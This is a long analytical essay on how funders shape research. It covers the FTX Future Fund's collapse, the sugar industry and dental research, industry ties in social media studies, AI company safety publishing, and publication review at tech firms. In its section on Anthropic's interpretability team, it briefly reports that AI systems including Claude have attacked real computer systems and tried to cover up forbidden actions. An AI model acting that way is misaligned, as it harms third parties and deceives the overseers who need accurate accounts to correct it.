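In the chatbot example, 70% of funded papers are reassuring, compared with 30% of the others. The same gap would appear if all the researchers had started at 30% and the company had then leaned on those it paid. A count of papers by funder can't distinguish these two histories, and neither can a rise in reassuring papers across the field. Someone has to follow the same researchers before, during and after the funding:

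| Funded researchers' reassuring papers | If the company selected them | If the company influenced them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before funding | 70% | 30% |
| During funding | 70% | 70% |
| After funding ends | 70%, but fewer papers | Falls back towards 30% |

Funders' choices and researchers' responses to funding will often both play a part. Researchers may adjust their work before a grant in the hope of getting one, or stay agreeable afterwards because they want another.

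Bak-Coleman and colleagues think industrial selection is a risk in technology research. They point out that Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted studies of labels that discourage users from sharing false claims, an approach that puts responsibility on users rather than on platform design. But they don't compare what those researchers worked on before and after the companies became involved, so we can't tell from their examples whether the companies chose researchers who were already doing this work or changed what they worked on.

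The reason for a change in funding also matters. If a company drops a researcher because her results have become unwelcome, as happened to Winkle, someone who compares the dates carelessly might think that losing the money changed her results. A useful test needs funding that starts or stops for reasons unrelated to the research. Such changes may be rare among donors. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022) found that philanthropic relationships become more entrenched over time, whereas federal grants tend to have fixed terms.

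*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) followed the staff of American laboratories whose public grants ran out. Staff earnings fell after an interruption in laboratories that relied on one major grant, but did not clearly change in laboratories with several. The fall was larger when the analysis included people who had stopped earning. This suggests that some left their jobs, so a loss of funding can change a field by removing people from it.

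New funders can also change what researchers produce. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues found that university researchers published less and patented more when federal money for a narrow field suddenly fell. In *The Color of Money*, Babina and colleagues report that private funding made up for the falling federal share, and attribute part of the difference in output to private funders' wish to own the results. This is grade 3 evidence because output changed when funding changed, but it concerns patents and careers, not whether conclusions became more favourable to a funder.

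### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety funding was also suddenly disrupted in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. It had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June 2022, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably not honour its commitments.

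Korbinian Kettnaker, one of those affected, had just started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge. The fund had promised him $158,000 but had not paid it. He could not find other money by his college's deadline and left in February 2023. If many people like him left, the field's output would change even if no one who stayed changed their views.

The collapse would make a good natural experiment because it was unrelated to the quality or conclusions of anyone's research. No published study appears to have used it to separate selection from influence, but such a study could work as follows.

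Researchers would use the fund's archived grant list to find everyone on it who worked on AI risk. They would compare people the fund had paid with people whose promised money never arrived. Because the fund had chosen both groups, its taste in researchers could not easily explain differences in how they changed afterwards. The paid group should include only people paid before mid-August 2022, because American bankruptcy law can force people to return payments received in the 90 days before a filing.

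Coders who did not know which group an author belonged to would then rate papers from the two years before the fund opened and the two years after it closed, recording whether each paper should make a reader more worried about AI. The estimated influence of the money is:

(paid group after − paid group before) − (unpaid group after − unpaid group before)

If the share of worrying papers rose from 50% to 65% in the paid group and from 50% to 60% in the unpaid group, the estimate would be 5 percentage points. Subtracting the unpaid group's rise matters because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy, which changed what nearly everyone in the field was writing about. The researchers would separately count how many people stopped publishing in each group to measure selection through departures.

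The sample is probably too small for a firm answer. Detecting an effect of 20 points would take about 190 papers in each of the four cells, and more if several came from the same author. Howcroft found at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants above $100,000, not all of whom worked on AI. The headline sums are also misleading, because FTX gave or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, but $500 million of that went to Anthropic, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*.

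Other donors also reduced the effect on grantees. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) spent $753,162 helping individual Future Fund grantees change careers, and it separately supported some affected organisations. The Future Fund had also existed for only nine months, so finding no influence would be weak evidence about donors who support the same people for a decade.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal

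In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz give, stopped funding a handful of areas and put off expanding into new ones. The areas it left made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said it did this because its leaders were stretched too thin, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

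One subject it declined to fund was digital minds, meaning whether AI systems could have experiences or moral status. *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities* soon announced fellowships and grants on the subject from Longview Philanthropy and two other funders, and by October 2025 Good Ventures was open to funding it again. Longview's *Request for Proposals* (2026) invited another round of applications, which closed in July.

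This episode is better for testing whether funding changes what researchers study than whether it changes what they conclude. Researchers could count papers on digital minds before the funding was withdrawn, during the gap and after it returned, and compare them with papers on neighbouring subjects that kept their funding. If papers on digital minds fell, they could check whether people had left the field, which is selection, or had stayed and changed subject. A change of subject would show that funding affected those people's choices, though they may have switched only because they needed an income.

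It is harder to tell whether grantees also avoided the subject in work that Good Ventures did not fund. *Science under Threat* (2026), a study of American economists, suggests a way to find out. It compared universities that depended heavily on federal money with less dependent ones, before and after the government began to target research on gender, race and the environment. Economists at the more dependent universities used the targeted terms less, even in papers that acknowledged no federal funding. The paper attributes this to self-censorship, but pressure from university administrators could also explain it, and some economists may have changed their vocabulary without changing their subject.

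To test Good Ventures' influence, researchers would rank organisations by the share of their 2023 income that came from it. If the most dependent ones wrote less on their own time about the subjects it had stopped funding, that would be grade 3 evidence of influence beyond the grants. Nobody appears to have published this comparison either. It would be weaker than a test based on FTX in one respect, because Good Ventures chose which areas to leave. If those areas were already declining, their later decline would be weak evidence of the effect of its money.

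### When picking researchers harms a field

Funders can fairly reply that picking people is their job. A cancer charity that gave equal sums to promising and hopeless projects would waste its donors' money, and nobody accuses cancer charities of bias for preferring scientists they believe in. Selection also shifts a field in the same way whether or not the funders are right. If the one-week questionnaire were the better test, the table above would show a field correcting its mistakes. Donors who thought that most computer scientists were underrating the dangers of AI could see their grants to a worried minority as such a correction, and we can't use a model of selection to determine whether they were right.

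Choosing whom to fund becomes harmful when a funder favours a method for its answers rather than its accuracy. This often shows in which grants the funder renews. Suppose it renews 80% of grants that produced welcome findings and 50% of grants that produced equally careful but unwelcome ones. The field will drift towards the findings the funder prefers, even if all its grantees are honest. Comparing renewal rates in this way works for an AI company that likes reassuring tests as well as for a donor who likes alarming ones.

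Even a funder with no preferred answer can do harm if everyone backs the same approach. Arora, Hasan and Miles (2025) argue in *If You Had One Shot* that the chance of solving a problem can fall when experimenters herd towards the most promising approach. Suppose one approach to making AI safe has a 50% chance of working, another has an independent 30% chance, and a few teams are enough to give either a full try. If all ten teams pursue the better one, the chance of success is 50%. If they split, the chance that at least one approach works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%. The danger is greater where one donor dominates, and Coefficient Giving expects to supply more than half of this year's money from the main AI safety donors.

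Slow feedback makes a bad choice harder to correct. Cardiologists could count deaths and abandon the drugs, but nobody can test whether advanced AI causes a catastrophe and then start again. Methods in AI safety could therefore stay popular for a long time even if they aren't good.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest giving out some money by lottery, usually after reviewers have removed the weak proposals. In their simulations, a random funder counteracted the company's influence. But they assumed that the average scientist's method pointed towards the truth, which guaranteed that random funding would help. It would help much less in a field that was mostly wrong. A more certain benefit of a lottery is that researchers could measure a grant's influence by comparing winners with applicants who lost the draw, without having to wait for an event like another funder's bankruptcy.

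## Measuring which research questions get funded

To find out whether funders have skewed which questions a field studies, researchers need an independent idea of what the field could have studied. Historians had a good idea of this for American research on tooth decay.

### The sugar industry and the National Caries Program

In 1966 the US National Institute of Dental Research began planning a programme to wipe out tooth decay within a decade. It launched the National Caries Program in 1971 (caries means tooth decay). *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, by Kearns and two colleagues, uses 319 documents to trace the sugar industry's part in the planning. Kearns found them in a university archive in Illinois, among the papers of a chemist who had advised the industry's research foundation, so no court had to release them.

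The foundation knew by 1950 that sugar damaged teeth. In its annual report that year, it said it wanted to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". It later helped chocolate and confectionery companies pay for work on a vaccine against decay and an enzyme to break up dental plaque. In October 1969 it convened a panel that included eight of the nine members of the institute's steering committee. The ninth member's research had identified table sugar as the worst cause of one kind of cavity. Later that year the foundation sent the institute a report on dental research.

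Kearns and colleagues compared this report with the institute's 1971 request for research proposals. They typed both documents in a fixed-width font, with about 12 words a line, and numbered the lines. They labelled each line as verbatim, paraphrased or different. A paraphrased line had to share some words with the other document and have the same overall meaning.

Of the 274 lines in the request that described research priorities, 110 (40%) matched the industry's report, and about a third of those 110 were verbatim copies. The institute used 78% of the industry's report, but most of the request did not match it, so quoting only the 78% makes the industry's share of the request sound much larger than it was.

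The overlap is good evidence that the institute used the industry's text, but it doesn't show who had the ideas first. In September 1969 the institute's scientific director told an industry symposium that the institute was already looking at the plaque enzyme, and that eliminating sugar was "not practical as a public health measure". The institute's committee discussed its priorities in October, before the industry submitted its report. Some of the matching lines may therefore reflect plans the institute already had. Kearns and colleagues also had no baseline, such as the share of the request that matched a report by dentists with no stake in sugar. If that share had been 30%, the 40% would be much weaker evidence of industry influence.

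A missing topic is better evidence that the agenda was tilted. In 1967 the institute's advisers named changes in diet as one of three main areas for research, and one of its scientists was working on a way to rank foods by how much decay they cause, which could have put sugary foods at the top. The industry's panel recommended studying the question, but the foundation left it out of its summary of the main approaches. In March 1970 scientists at the institute's own conference reviewed 12 possible tests and nobody argued against developing a standard one, but the 1971 request omitted the topic.

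The omission had lasting effects because the institute was the main funder of American dental research. It didn't begin developing a standard test until 1977, and by then the enzyme had failed in human trials. Basil Bibby, who sat on both the industry's panel and the institute's committee, later recalled that it had approved only "one or two small research grants" on the subject. But the industry's report had also covered dental sealants and fluoride applied to the teeth, which became the programme's most successful treatments.

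These documents are grade 4 evidence of what the industry wanted, but weaker evidence that it controlled the outcome. Kearns and colleagues found no request to drop the food research, and they say it is unclear why the institute thought cutting sugar was impractical. They also had papers from only one trade association and could not interview anyone involved.

The same comparison would work for AI. Researchers could compare a government's call for AI safety research with the advice it received from AI companies, philanthropies and campaigners, then list the topics that several independent groups proposed but the government left out.

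### Topic clusters in social media research

Matching lines by hand is practical for two documents but not for a whole field. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) took 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and some of their sister journals, sorted them by topic, and checked which topics had the most ties to industry.

They first looked for disclosable ties, meaning past funding, employment or collaboration that a journal's rules would require an author to report. The rules cover the previous three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. To find ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, they searched publication databases and companies' lists of awards instead of relying on the disclosures in each paper.

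The study found disclosable ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% revealed any link to industry, even counting the authors' affiliations and acknowledgements. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties.

The 49% includes some papers with fairly weak ties. A Google grant counts even if the paper is about Twitter, and so does having recently written a paper with a Microsoft employee. A paper also counts if only one of its authors has a tie, so the share of papers with ties is much higher than the share of authors with ties, which was 21%. If 20% of authors had ties and every paper had four authors picked at random, 59% of papers (1 − 0.8⁴) would have at least one author with a tie.

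But the search missed a lot of funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the papers and found that public data showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded these editors. About a third of the papers with academic editors were handled by one with a disclosable tie, and none of these ties appeared in the published papers. They estimate that 80% of all the papers had a link to industry through an author, editor or reviewer. This figure is less reliable than the 49% because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the 82 reviewers who agreed to be named.

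Industry support was concentrated among a few authors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues measured it in company-years, so an author who worked with both Meta and Google for three years would have six. The average was 1.27 and the maximum was 33. The top 10% of authors had 79% of the total. Some of this concentration arises because only 21% of authors had any ties. But if those authors had shared the support equally, the top 10% would have had nearly half of it, so the companies evidently also returned to the same people.

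To sort the papers by topic, the team compared their reference lists. Two papers that cite many of the same works are probably about similar things. Software linked such papers and identified five groups with many links inside them and few to other papers. The researchers labelled these groups misinformation sharing, platform dynamics, mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour.

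If ties were unrelated to topic, about 49% of the papers in each group should have them. In a group of 80, that is about 39 papers, though chance variation makes anything from 30 to 48 unsurprising. Papers on mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour fitted this expectation. Papers on misinformation sharing had ties more often than expected, and papers on platform dynamics had them less often. The misinformation papers often described experiments on people who share false headlines, which draws attention to users' choices. Research on platform dynamics seems more likely to reveal harm from the platforms themselves.

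This is grade 2 evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether companies changed what researchers studied or supported people who were already studying convenient topics (industrial selection). They also can't tell whether ties help researchers become prominent or prominent researchers attract ties. Their results may not apply to less prestigious journals, and the study compared broad topics, not findings.

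Another reason for caution is that papers by the same team aren't independent of each other. Because industry support is so concentrated, one productive group that runs experiments on headlines could account for much of the excess in misinformation research. The abstracts in the platform dynamics group also emphasised the structure and dynamics of networks. If many of those papers are mathematical models, their authors may have had few industry ties because they needed nothing from the companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the topic as "underfunded by industry", but they measured authors' ties, not how much money went to each subject.

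Other researchers can't easily check these points because the team has not released its data, which would identify individual scientists. The team discloses its ties, including one to a university centre that received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

### What AI companies publish on safety

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the topics of safety and reliability research at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used keywords and an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 safety and reliability papers from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. A model then assigned each of the 1,178 to one of eight topics based on its title and abstract. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit for its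 share of the authors.

Papers on safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment (getting models to behave as people intend). Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of AI and with problems that appear once people are using it. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Dividing their counts by each group's total output on generative AI gives these rates:

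| Subject of the search | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical settings | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation and spam | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" risks from AI in use. The table supports this for medicine and misinformation, but companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, so companies have a commercial reason to work on accuracy. The same incentive may draw them away from problems that mostly harm people other than their customers.

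Strauss and colleagues used a crude search that included "addictive" but not "companionship" or "dependence", so it could miss papers on people who form relationships with chatbots. They also left out system cards, the reports companies publish about new models, even though these discuss risks such as persuasion. They don't report having human readers check the model's topic labels.

The researchers have interests of their own. They work for the AI Disclosures Project and recommend that companies disclose more, and one of their three funders, the Omidyar Network, has also joined the Humanity AI pledge. These interests don't affect the counts, which others can repeat, but they are a reason to look harder at the researchers' explanation for the gap. The researchers attribute the gap to commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, meaning a preoccupation with existential risk, but they didn't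 test either cause.

Authors' employers also don't reliably show who funded a paper, because companies pay for some university research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) identified funders from the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 10% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022.

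Gnewuch and colleagues' evidence that topics differ by funding source is modest. The ten fields that company-funded papers cited most received 77% of those papers' citations, 75% of citations from papers with public or nonprofit funding, and 72% of citations from unfunded papers. They also describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular because it cites other industry-funded work more than average. But by the same measure, the other two groups cited work from their own group even more.

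Their data end in 2022 and don't separate safety from other AI research. To count safety topics by funder, researchers could read papers' acknowledgements, as Gnewuch and colleagues did, and sort the papers as Strauss and colleagues did. They would need to separate philanthropies from governments, which Gnewuch and colleagues put in one category. Otherwise they would group grants from Coefficient Giving, whose donors worry about catastrophic risks, with grants from public science agencies.

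### Do companies just study what they know?

AI companies could reply that they study what they have the data and skill to study. Engineers with access to unreleased models will naturally write about training and testing them, while a university with a teaching hospital will write more about medicine. This explains some of the table well. Few AI companies treat patients, so we would expect them to publish less medical research than universities.

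Differences in data and skill explain the figures on persuasion and flattery less well. Companies have records of enormous numbers of people's conversations with their chatbots, and outsiders see very little of this data. If data and skill determined topics, companies should publish on these behaviours much more often than universities, but the two rates were about the same. The numbers are small, though (6 company papers and 16 university papers). Privacy may also limit what companies can publish from customers' conversations, and some of their research is never published.

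The low figure for universities also suggests that corporate interests don't explain the whole gap. Strauss and colleagues argue that outsiders lack the data to study AI in use and that companies lack the incentive. They could be right, but a simpler possible explanation is that the keyword search missed much of the relevant work in both groups.

A better test would compare topics that need the same data and skills but have different commercial consequences. The same chat records can show how criminals misuse a chatbot and how lonely customers come to depend on it. Researchers who study misuse mostly blame users, while those who study dependence mostly blame the product. If a company published 30 studies of misuse and 3 of dependence, a lack of data or skill would not easily explain the difference. The company might still think misuse was the more serious problem, so whoever runs the test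 should also ask independent experts to rank the two. Strauss and colleagues say that companies' occasional risk disclosures focus almost entirely on malicious use, but they don't count the disclosures.

Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a team that studies how Claude affects people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships. In March 2026 the team published a study in which nearly 81,000 users took part. It also offers data to outside researchers, which makes another test possible. If outsiders used those data to answer questions about harm that Anthropic had not published on, that would show Anthropic had the data to study them. The test would miss some topics because Anthropic decides which data to share.

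### Anthropic's interpretability team changes its priorities

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does by examining its internals. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this "a task of overriding importance". The company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts that people can make sense of. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reported that over the previous year the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

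Lindsey gives several reasons. Fully explaining how models work has proved difficult, while translating their internal activity into text has gone better. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss signs of trouble. Anthropic also increasingly needs to investigate bad behaviour, because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

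These are all scientific or safety reasons, but they also suit a company that sells AI. Customers and investors want products that don't attack anyone, and tools that catch misbehaviour make a product easier to sell. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and had filed its prospectus by 27 October (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The filing can't explain a shift that was under way for most of the preceding year, although companies start preparing for a share sale long before they file.

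Outside researchers have found problems with the kind of work the team is moving away from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random settings. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis similarly appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people.

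This supports Lindsey's first reason, but the newer methods may have the same weakness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's method for turning a model's internal activity into text. One part describes the activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful to what the model is doing. The team checked its findings with other methods. It also released its code, so outsiders can test whether the method produces convincing but meaningless descriptions of a network with random settings.

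Some researchers also dispute how badly the older, more ambitious agenda is going. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks are tangled, and that they can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI start-up, so he has a stake in this argument too. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Sam Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. If that agenda also attracts commercial interest, leaving it isn't in itself a sign of commercial pressure.

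Anthropic also continued some of its basic work. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examined an obstacle to reading a network the way people read a computer program.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* a year before Lindsey's announcement. The two teams may have reached the same conclusion from the same disappointing results, but both also work for companies that sell AI. University and nonprofit teams would make a better comparison. If they left the older agenda at about the same rate as company teams, commercial pressure would be a less likely explanation. It would be more likely if only company teams left, although those teams also have better access to the newest models and may have seen problems earlier.

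The most direct evidence would be Anthropic's planning documents from the past year. They would strongly support the scientific explanation if researchers proposed the change after a run of failed experiments, and the commercial one if managers proposed it while those experiments were still going well and gave sales or the share offering as the reason. They might also show that both mattered.

Without those documents, outsiders could list the team's projects from 2025 and ask independent researchers to rate each one for scientific promise, usefulness for safety and usefulness for selling Claude, without telling them which projects the team had dropped. If the team had mostly kept projects that scored well on scientific promise and safety, that would fit its published reasons. If projects with equal scores on those two measures survived more often when they were useful for sales, commercial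 interest would be the better explanation.

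## AI companies as funders and subjects of research

Anthropic decides what its own interpretability team works on, as any employer would. AI companies can also influence outside researchers, because they fund many of them and control the models and data those researchers need. Tobacco companies had less control of this kind, since any university could buy cigarettes and test the smoke, whereas outside researchers can't test an AI model unless its developer gives them access.

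### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) is the best-known comparison between technology and tobacco companies as research funders. It took four goals from histories of tobacco funding and looked for similar behaviour at 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris's programme for recruiting scientists.

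| Goal | Tobacco example | Technology example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look socially responsible | In a 1990 trial, jurors saw a list of the universities that the industry's research council supported | Google publicised how many papers it had released on responsible AI |
| Influence universities' events and decisions | Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a Toronto law conference after students helped bring charges over a cigarette sale to a minor | At least two of the 14 companies sponsored NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, at the top level every year from 2015 |
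| Influence what scientists study | The research council moved money from the effects of smoking to the basic science of cancer | Google made its researchers consult policy and public relations staff on certain topics |
| Find receptive academics | Philip Morris looked for European scientists who might testify against rules on secondhand smoke | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund |

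Some of these pairs match better than others. Imperial Tobacco punished a university, whereas the NeurIPS sponsors may have gained only publicity. Schmidt's foundation belongs to him, not to Google. Like the Science for Profit Model, the comparison leaves out governments and charities, which also sponsor conferences and seek advice on whom to fund.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money can shift research even when the funder doesn't intend it to. They do not claim that technology companies set out to influence academics, and they say they can't prove intent without the kind of documents that lawsuits extracted from tobacco companies.

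To measure how common this funding was, they listed 267 tenure-track computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto and searched their websites and CVs. They recorded whether each professor had ever received a grant or award from one of the 14 companies, and entered "unknown" if there was too little public information to tell.

| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as a share of those known |
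| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All computer science (267) | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI (135) | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| At least one AI ethics paper since 2015 (49) | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The share of all professors who had taken company money could be from 29%, if none of the 118 whose funding is unknown had taken any, to 73%, if all of them had.

Abdalla and Abdalla point out that the share with company funding is higher among ethics researchers than among computer scientists in general. But it is just as high among AI researchers overall, so these figures are not evidence that companies singled out ethicists. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted graduate funding and past jobs, 97% of the ethics researchers with known records had a company tie, against 88% of the AI researchers. The ethics group had only 33 people, so that gap amounts to about three professors.

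The Grey Hoodie paper says that 58% of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", which is more than its data can support. The data record only whether a professor had ever received such money, so a professor who won one small award years ago counts the same as one whose laboratory depends on Google. Retellings exaggerate the findings further. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* (2022) says that 84% of computer science professors receive industry funding. In the Grey Hoodie data, 84% is the share of professors with any industry tie, including an old internship, among those with known records at four elite universities.

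Academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial", according to Williams (2021) in *The paper has been very divisive*. The brothers partly invited this reaction by choosing tobacco as their comparison. They write that they wanted to "leverage the negative gut reaction" to it, because colleagues who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research and trusted peer review to prevent it. Their doubt about peer review is reasonable, since it did not protect tobacco research. But disgust at cigarette companies is not evidence that a Google grant changed anything, and the brothers concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

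Mohamed Abdalla once interned at Google, so he would count as having industry ties under his own broader measure. He disclosed the internship and said in the Future of Life Institute's *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020) that he could not assume he had escaped the company's influence. Google used the same kind of argument against its critics in 2017, when it questioned a report on its funding of academics because its rival Oracle paid the group that wrote the report.

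All of this is grade 1 evidence. The brothers counted ties and did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote.

### Review before publication

Researchers at technology companies usually sign confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish. The most famous dispute over this approval involved Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. In a draft, they discussed the models' carbon footprint and their tendency to repeat abusive language and stereotypes, according to VentureBeat (2022).

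Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for doing so, and within days she no longer worked there. Gebru says Google fired her for resisting. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that she refused to retract "published work", but the paper was published only after the dispute, in March 2021, so the case bears on how companies review research before publication.

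Dean may have given the real reason, since reviewers often send papers back for missing references. Someone with access to Google's review files could check whether the company held papers that praised its models to the same standard. But his account is harder to accept as the whole story because documents leaked in December 2020, the month Gebru left, show that Google told researchers to "strike a positive tone". Those documents and the rule about consulting public relations staff are grade 4 evidence that Google sought control over how its researchers wrote about sensitive topics. They don't show how many papers changed as a result.

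More recent reports describe tighter limits on publishing. Technology companies have published less as competition has grown, according to Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025). In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper that made Google's Gemini model look less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws.

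If both stories are true, DeepMind was avoiding trouble in general as well as protecting its own product. Commercial secrecy explains much of the rest, because rivals built their businesses on research Google had published. But a delay that protects trade secrets can also keep bad news from the public, and when a paper doesn't appear, outsiders can't tell which of the two happened.

OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its economic research. In December 2025 Wired reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left the company after finding it hard to publish high-quality research. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI. The company replied that it had widened the scope of its economic research, and an executive told staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as raise problems. Cunningham's message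 is good evidence of how one researcher saw his job. A manager's instruction to drop a finding would be much stronger evidence of control, but nobody has published one.

Companies can also publish only the work that turned out well. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a paper in which Facebook employees reported that banning several key accounts had greatly reduced hate speech. They know of no published Facebook research on a measure that failed, though the company must have tried some that did. Medical journals dealt with this problem by requiring companies to register trials in advance, so that readers can see when results are never published.

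### Access, grants and hiring

Researchers outside a company avoid its review process but often need its data. For a study of the 2020 US election, Meta worked with two academics who already had ties to the company. They could choose their team only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters on a factory only while someone measures its pollution. The terms of the project are grade 4 evidence that Meta had control over who took part and what they tested. They don't show whether Meta ever used that control to avoid a bad result.

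A company can also choose its standard for statistical significance. In one of its own studies, Meta counted benefits to users' wellbeing as significant if p was below 0.1, a lenient threshold. In the election study, people who left the platform became less likely to vote for Donald Trump (p = 0.015). Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised p to 0.076, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant, although it would have met Meta's threshold for benefits. The correction was sound practice in a study with many outcomes. The problem is that the two studies used different standards, and one pair of studies can't show whether the inconsistency was deliberate.

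These cases come from social media, where researchers have fought over access for a decade. The problem is worse with AI models, because outsiders usually see only the finished model, through an interface the company runs, and need permission to study earlier versions, training data or customers' conversations. Anthropic now gives some evaluators access much like an employee's, but few academics have this.

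Grants influence researchers more gently. Thinking Machines Lab's credits, for example, can be spent only on its own service, so they steer researchers towards that service whatever the researchers conclude about it. Mark Zuckerberg has given to more than 100 university campuses, personally or through Meta, according to Tech Transparency Project research reported by The Washington Post and relayed by Slashdot. Recipients don't always mention the money. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people it has funded, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company's support. Since most academics publish several papers, many recipients must have left out the acknowledgement or written about something else.

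The clearest evidence that a technology company hoped to use academics politically concerns competition law. Williams reports that a document leaked in October 2020 showed Google planned to enlist "academic allies" against European rules on digital markets. A former member of Google's policy staff said he had used a professor's work to influence policy. Google has said that policy influence plays no part in its academic collaborations, but this grade 4 evidence of intent contradicts that. No comparable document has appeared about research on AI safety.

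Finally, a company can hire the researchers. In 2004, about 21% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Meta reportedly offered one researcher a package worth $250 million, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026). That is about 70% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. Universities can't match such offers, and a critic of the company who accepts one must then submit her papers to it for approval.

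Abdalla told ITPro Today that the academics who stayed at universities were funded by the companies and so "in a way hired by them". This goes too far, since a professor with tenure can lose a grant and keep her job. Google replied that companies and universities should develop the science of AI together, and that it still routinely publishes its work. Companies do have equipment and data that universities lack, and many researchers move for those as much as for the pay. Even when they have good reasons to move, there are fewer independent researchers after they leave.

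### Companies that warn about their own products

Tobacco executives spent decades telling the public that nobody had proved cigarettes dangerous. The heads of the leading AI companies say that their products could cause a catastrophe. On one day at the end of November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the most advanced AI, as VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported. Manufactured doubt can't explain this, so people have proposed other explanations:

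| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
| --- | --- |
| Sincere concern | Warnings that began before the business did, private statements that match them, and costly action that nobody forced |
| Marketing | Warnings that stress how powerful the product is, timed around launches and fundraising |
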